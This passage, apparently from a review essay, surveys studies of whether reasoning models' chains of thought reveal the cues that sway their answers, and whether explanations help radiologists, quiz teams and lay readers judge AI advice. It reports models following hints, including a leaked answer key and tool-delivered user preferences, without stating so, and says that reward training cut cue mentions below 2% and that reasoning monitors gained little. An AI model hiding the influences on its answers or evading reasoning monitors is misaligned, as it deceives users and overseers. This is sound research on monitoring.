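*CRoS* (2026) uses cues that point to wrong answers and only questions that the model gets right without the cue, so a switch to the cued answer is unlikely to be an ordinary mistake. It also uses open-ended questions. With multiple choice, a model that changes its answer for some other reason can land on the cued option by chance.

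Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) traces the approach to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert. The features changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, then tested two reasoning models with six types of cue. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the cues 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the cue tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length was not a sign of completeness. When reinforcement learning taught a model to exploit the cues for reward, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

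Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, with 498 multiple-choice questions. The cues changed the answer in 10,276 runs, and the reasoning mentioned the cue in 69.7% of these. Rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size was a weak predictor of the rate.

The number of mentions varied widely with both the type of cue and the counting method. For the strict count in the table, a language model judged whether the reasoning depended on the cue. For the loose count, any matching keyword counted as a mention, and a panel of three models judged only the remaining cases.

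| Cue in the prompt | Strict count | Loose count |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden-looking tags contain the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but it seems that it often didn't present the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. A reader could easily take such a mention as background.

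Rates from different studies are also hard to compare. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, against 39% in the earlier test. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the new cues were more explicit, that the judge used a broader definition of a mention, and that the provider may have updated the model.

In a rougher keyword count, an average of about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the cue, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young describes this as suppression, though a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer usually won't learn about the cue.

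### Cues that arrive through a tool

Language models now often work with emails, notes and search results that they fetch with tools, so a cue can appear outside the user's message. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested cues in both places on 15 models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. In one scenario, the model assesses a county's vote on resettling Afghan refugees and is given evidence that the user is liberal or conservative. This evidence appears either in the user's message or in what a tool returns. It is either a summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model must infer the user's politics.

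The researchers did not count a passing mention of the user's politics. They looked for a stated decision to tailor the answer, because a chain can mention a preference once and then argue for that side as if on the merits. They also measured how often an answer followed the preference without such a statement:

unstated following = (share of answers that follow the cue) × (1 − share of those whose reasoning states the decision)

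If half of the answers follow the cue and the decision appears in the reasoning for 60% of those, then 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of all answers follow the cue with the decision missing from the reasoning.

In all 15 models, the decision to follow a cue appeared in the reasoning less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user, and less often when the model had to infer the preference. The rate of following a cue without mentioning it in the reasoning was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for cues from tools. Telling the models to attribute information to its source did not reliably close the gap, and neither did telling them that a system would monitor their reasoning.

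Gema and colleagues also asked another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to detect tailored answers. When it was given the reasoning along with the prompt and answer, its AUC was between 0.71 and 0.73. Including the reasoning raised the AUC by only 0.010 to 0.019 for cues in the user's message and had no detectable benefit for cues from tools. The reasoning helped a weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, slightly more, and did so in every condition.

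Following a preference is not always a fault. The test included cues about whether the user was an expert or a novice, and tailoring may be welcome in those cases. The results still matter to someone who reads the reasoning to find out why the model gave its answer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) states that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Whether a missing cue makes the reasoning unfaithful

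In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that the cue test confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. No short text can describe everything that happens in a network, so a chain of thought may omit the cue and still describe other steps that mattered.

On three small models, the cue test classified at least 80% of the chains as unfaithful. The researchers then replaced those chains with three dots. In many settings, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases, which shows that the text had been affecting the answer. They also found that part of a cue's influence passed through chains that never mentioned the cue.

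A further test asks whether a mention would turn up if the model wrote several chains. If n chains lead to the cued answer and c of them mention the cue, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen chains mentions it is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With ten chains, two mentions and k = 3, this gives 1 − 56/120 ≈ 53%. For Gemma 3 4B, the figure reached almost 90% at k = 16 when the cue was a professor's opinion. The other two models stayed below 50%, and extra chains hardly helped when the cue was a data tag or a visual mark.

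This objection is right about the word "faithful", but it is little help to someone looking for shortcuts. A cue that favours answer B can lead the model to write arguments for B, and those arguments can then lead it to answer B. The chain affects the answer, but the reader does not learn about the cue. Users also normally see one chain, not 16. If each chain had a 13% chance of mentioning the cue, at least one of 16 chains would mention it about 89% of the time, but a user reading a single chain would miss it 87% of the time.

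### Radiologists shown three formats

Even incomplete reasoning might help people judge an answer. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 radiologists in the United States each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans, which gave 2,020 assessments. Twenty-four of them worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4, with any errors left in, in one of three formats:

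- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation (24 radiologists)
- a list of the five likeliest diagnoses, each with a short justification (30)
- step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis (23)

The table compares each group's accuracy with that of the radiologists who worked alone. The last column shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 when GPT-4 was wrong. Where that column has two figures, the first is for cases with a correct explanation and the second for cases with an incorrect one.

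| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval | Matched a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 | −1.8 to 11.8 | 25%, 31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on list), 80% (anywhere on list) | +2.5 | −4.0 to 9.0 | 63%, 80% (first on list) |
| Step by step | 80% | +12.2 | 5.3 to 19.2 | 30% |

Step-by-step reasoning gave the best results, 7.2 points above the single diagnosis (p = 0.040) and 9.7 above the list (p = 0.004). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors.

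The last column supports that conclusion only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning matched wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a single diagnosis. The two groups differed more when GPT-4 was right, matching its diagnosis in 91% to 94% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 81% to 90% with a single diagnosis. Accepting more right answers without accepting more wrong ones still improves calibration, and Bansal and colleagues did not find that improvement on beer reviews or logic questions.

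The radiologists may not have achieved this by checking the steps. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right but its reasoning contained errors, 94% still gave the same diagnosis, slightly more than when the reasoning was also correct. The wrong diagnoses came from different cases in each format (five for the single diagnosis, seven for the first on the list and four for step-by-step reasoning), so some may have been easier to reject than others. Nobody recorded the radiologists' own diagnoses before they saw the advice, so those who agreed with a wrong diagnosis may have made the same mistake independently.

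Part of the benefit came from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made it right on 16 cases instead of 15. For radiologists who follow about 90% of correct advice, one more correct case in 20 could add up to 4.5 points, more than half of the 7.2-point difference. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the advice was correct (p = 0.016). But the researchers found no significant advantage when they kept only the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. Accuracy on those cases was 89.6% with a single diagnosis, 95.8% with the list and 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning. These percentages imply only eight such cases, too few to rule out a real benefit.

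GPT-4 alone also did better than any of the groups. A radiologist who accepted every step-by-step diagnosis would have scored 80%, so the gain in average accuracy does not by itself show that the radiologists judged well when to accept the advice.

### Longer explanations, sources and inconsistencies

Length does not explain why step-by-step reasoning beat the list, since the list was slightly longer, averaging 209 words to the reasoning's 189. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of length with 301 participants. According to Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Koch suggests that people treat fluent, detailed prose as a sign of expertise.

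*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that chains of thought and explanations written afterwards made participants more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Participants had no way to verify the answers. Only a "dual" explanation improved their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kim and colleagues (2025) compared explanations with sources and found that explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources that people could verify reduced reliance on wrong answers and supported reliance on right ones. Inconsistencies also served as a cue that an answer was unreliable. They are useful because readers can notice a contradiction without knowing the right answer.

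But people may not act on what they notice. Martin-Boyle and colleagues built an interface that splits a model's answer into separate claims and marks those that the source documents do not support. Twenty-six researchers edited a language model's text with this interface and with an ordinary one that showed citations. They trusted the model less with the new interface, but there was no measurable difference in how much of its text they changed. Trust ratings alone would therefore have made the interface look more protective than it was. The participants were short of time, and some found the display cluttered.

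### Explanations that cite the question

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at which features of an explanation people respond to, using a quiz tournament in which 23 experienced players competed in teams over 24 matches. On each bonus question, a team agreed on an answer and then saw the answers, confidence scores and explanations of two AI systems before giving its final answer. The teams' accuracy rose from 42.8% to 81.7%. This was higher than the 59.4% they would have scored by picking one of the two AI answers at random, and the 77.6% they would have scored by picking the right one whenever either system had it.

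Explanations that cited specific clues from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%, meaning that teams more often abandoned a wrong answer. In one round, one system agreed with the players' answer with 95% confidence, while another gave a different answer with 80% confidence. The players preferred the second system's explanation because it cited the text of the question, and they switched to its answer, which was correct.

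Gor and colleagues state the 12% figure in the main text without showing how they calculated it, so it could mean percent or percentage points. They also did not assign explanations at random, so the systems that cited clues may have been better at the questions. When teams revised an answer, an observer attributed 4.4% of their decisions to explanations and 54.8%, the largest share, to agreement between the AI systems.

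The researchers also measured 57 features of each explanation and tested how well each feature predicted whether the AI answer was right and whether the team chose it. The best predictors of a right answer included a language model's ratings of how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question (76% accuracy) and how coherent its reasoning was (72%). The teams' choices depended more on surface features, such as the presence of quotations (70%) and overlapping words (63%). Only the use of evidence was among the six best predictors of both. An explanation that quotes the question can still accompany a wrong answer, because a system can quote a clue that doesn't support its answer.

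### What readers can check

In one tournament question, two AI systems had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One reasoned correctly but made an arithmetic mistake and answered carbon, with 93% confidence. The other answered nitrogen, with 87% confidence. Nitrogen is correct, because boron is element 5, fluorine is element 9, and the midpoint is element 7. The wrong answer had the higher confidence score, but a reader can check the arithmetic in seconds.

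An explanation helps when right answers pass a check like this more often than wrong ones. Similarly, a normal-looking heatmap is reassuring only if models that rely on shortcuts seldom produce one. If a model writes just as fluently when it is wrong, its fluency may persuade readers but doesn't help them tell which answers to accept. The check must also be easy enough that people will bother to do it, as in the experiments with lay users.

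This may be why the list of five diagnoses did badly. It gave radiologists several names but little reasoning to compare with the scan. Spitzer and colleagues add that a list of five can seem complete, which discourages people from looking beyond it.

Checking the stated evidence does not reveal cues that the reasoning omits. A radiologist can confirm that a scan shows the shadow described in the reasoning, but not that the model would have given the same diagnosis without a hospital tag. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants who read reasoning chains containing deliberate errors seldom detected omissions, perhaps because readers fill in missing steps themselves. Their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the answer, even when the reasoning was flawed. A user who suspects a particular cue can delete it from the prompt and ask again without access to the model's internals,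 but the reasoning may give no hint of the cue.
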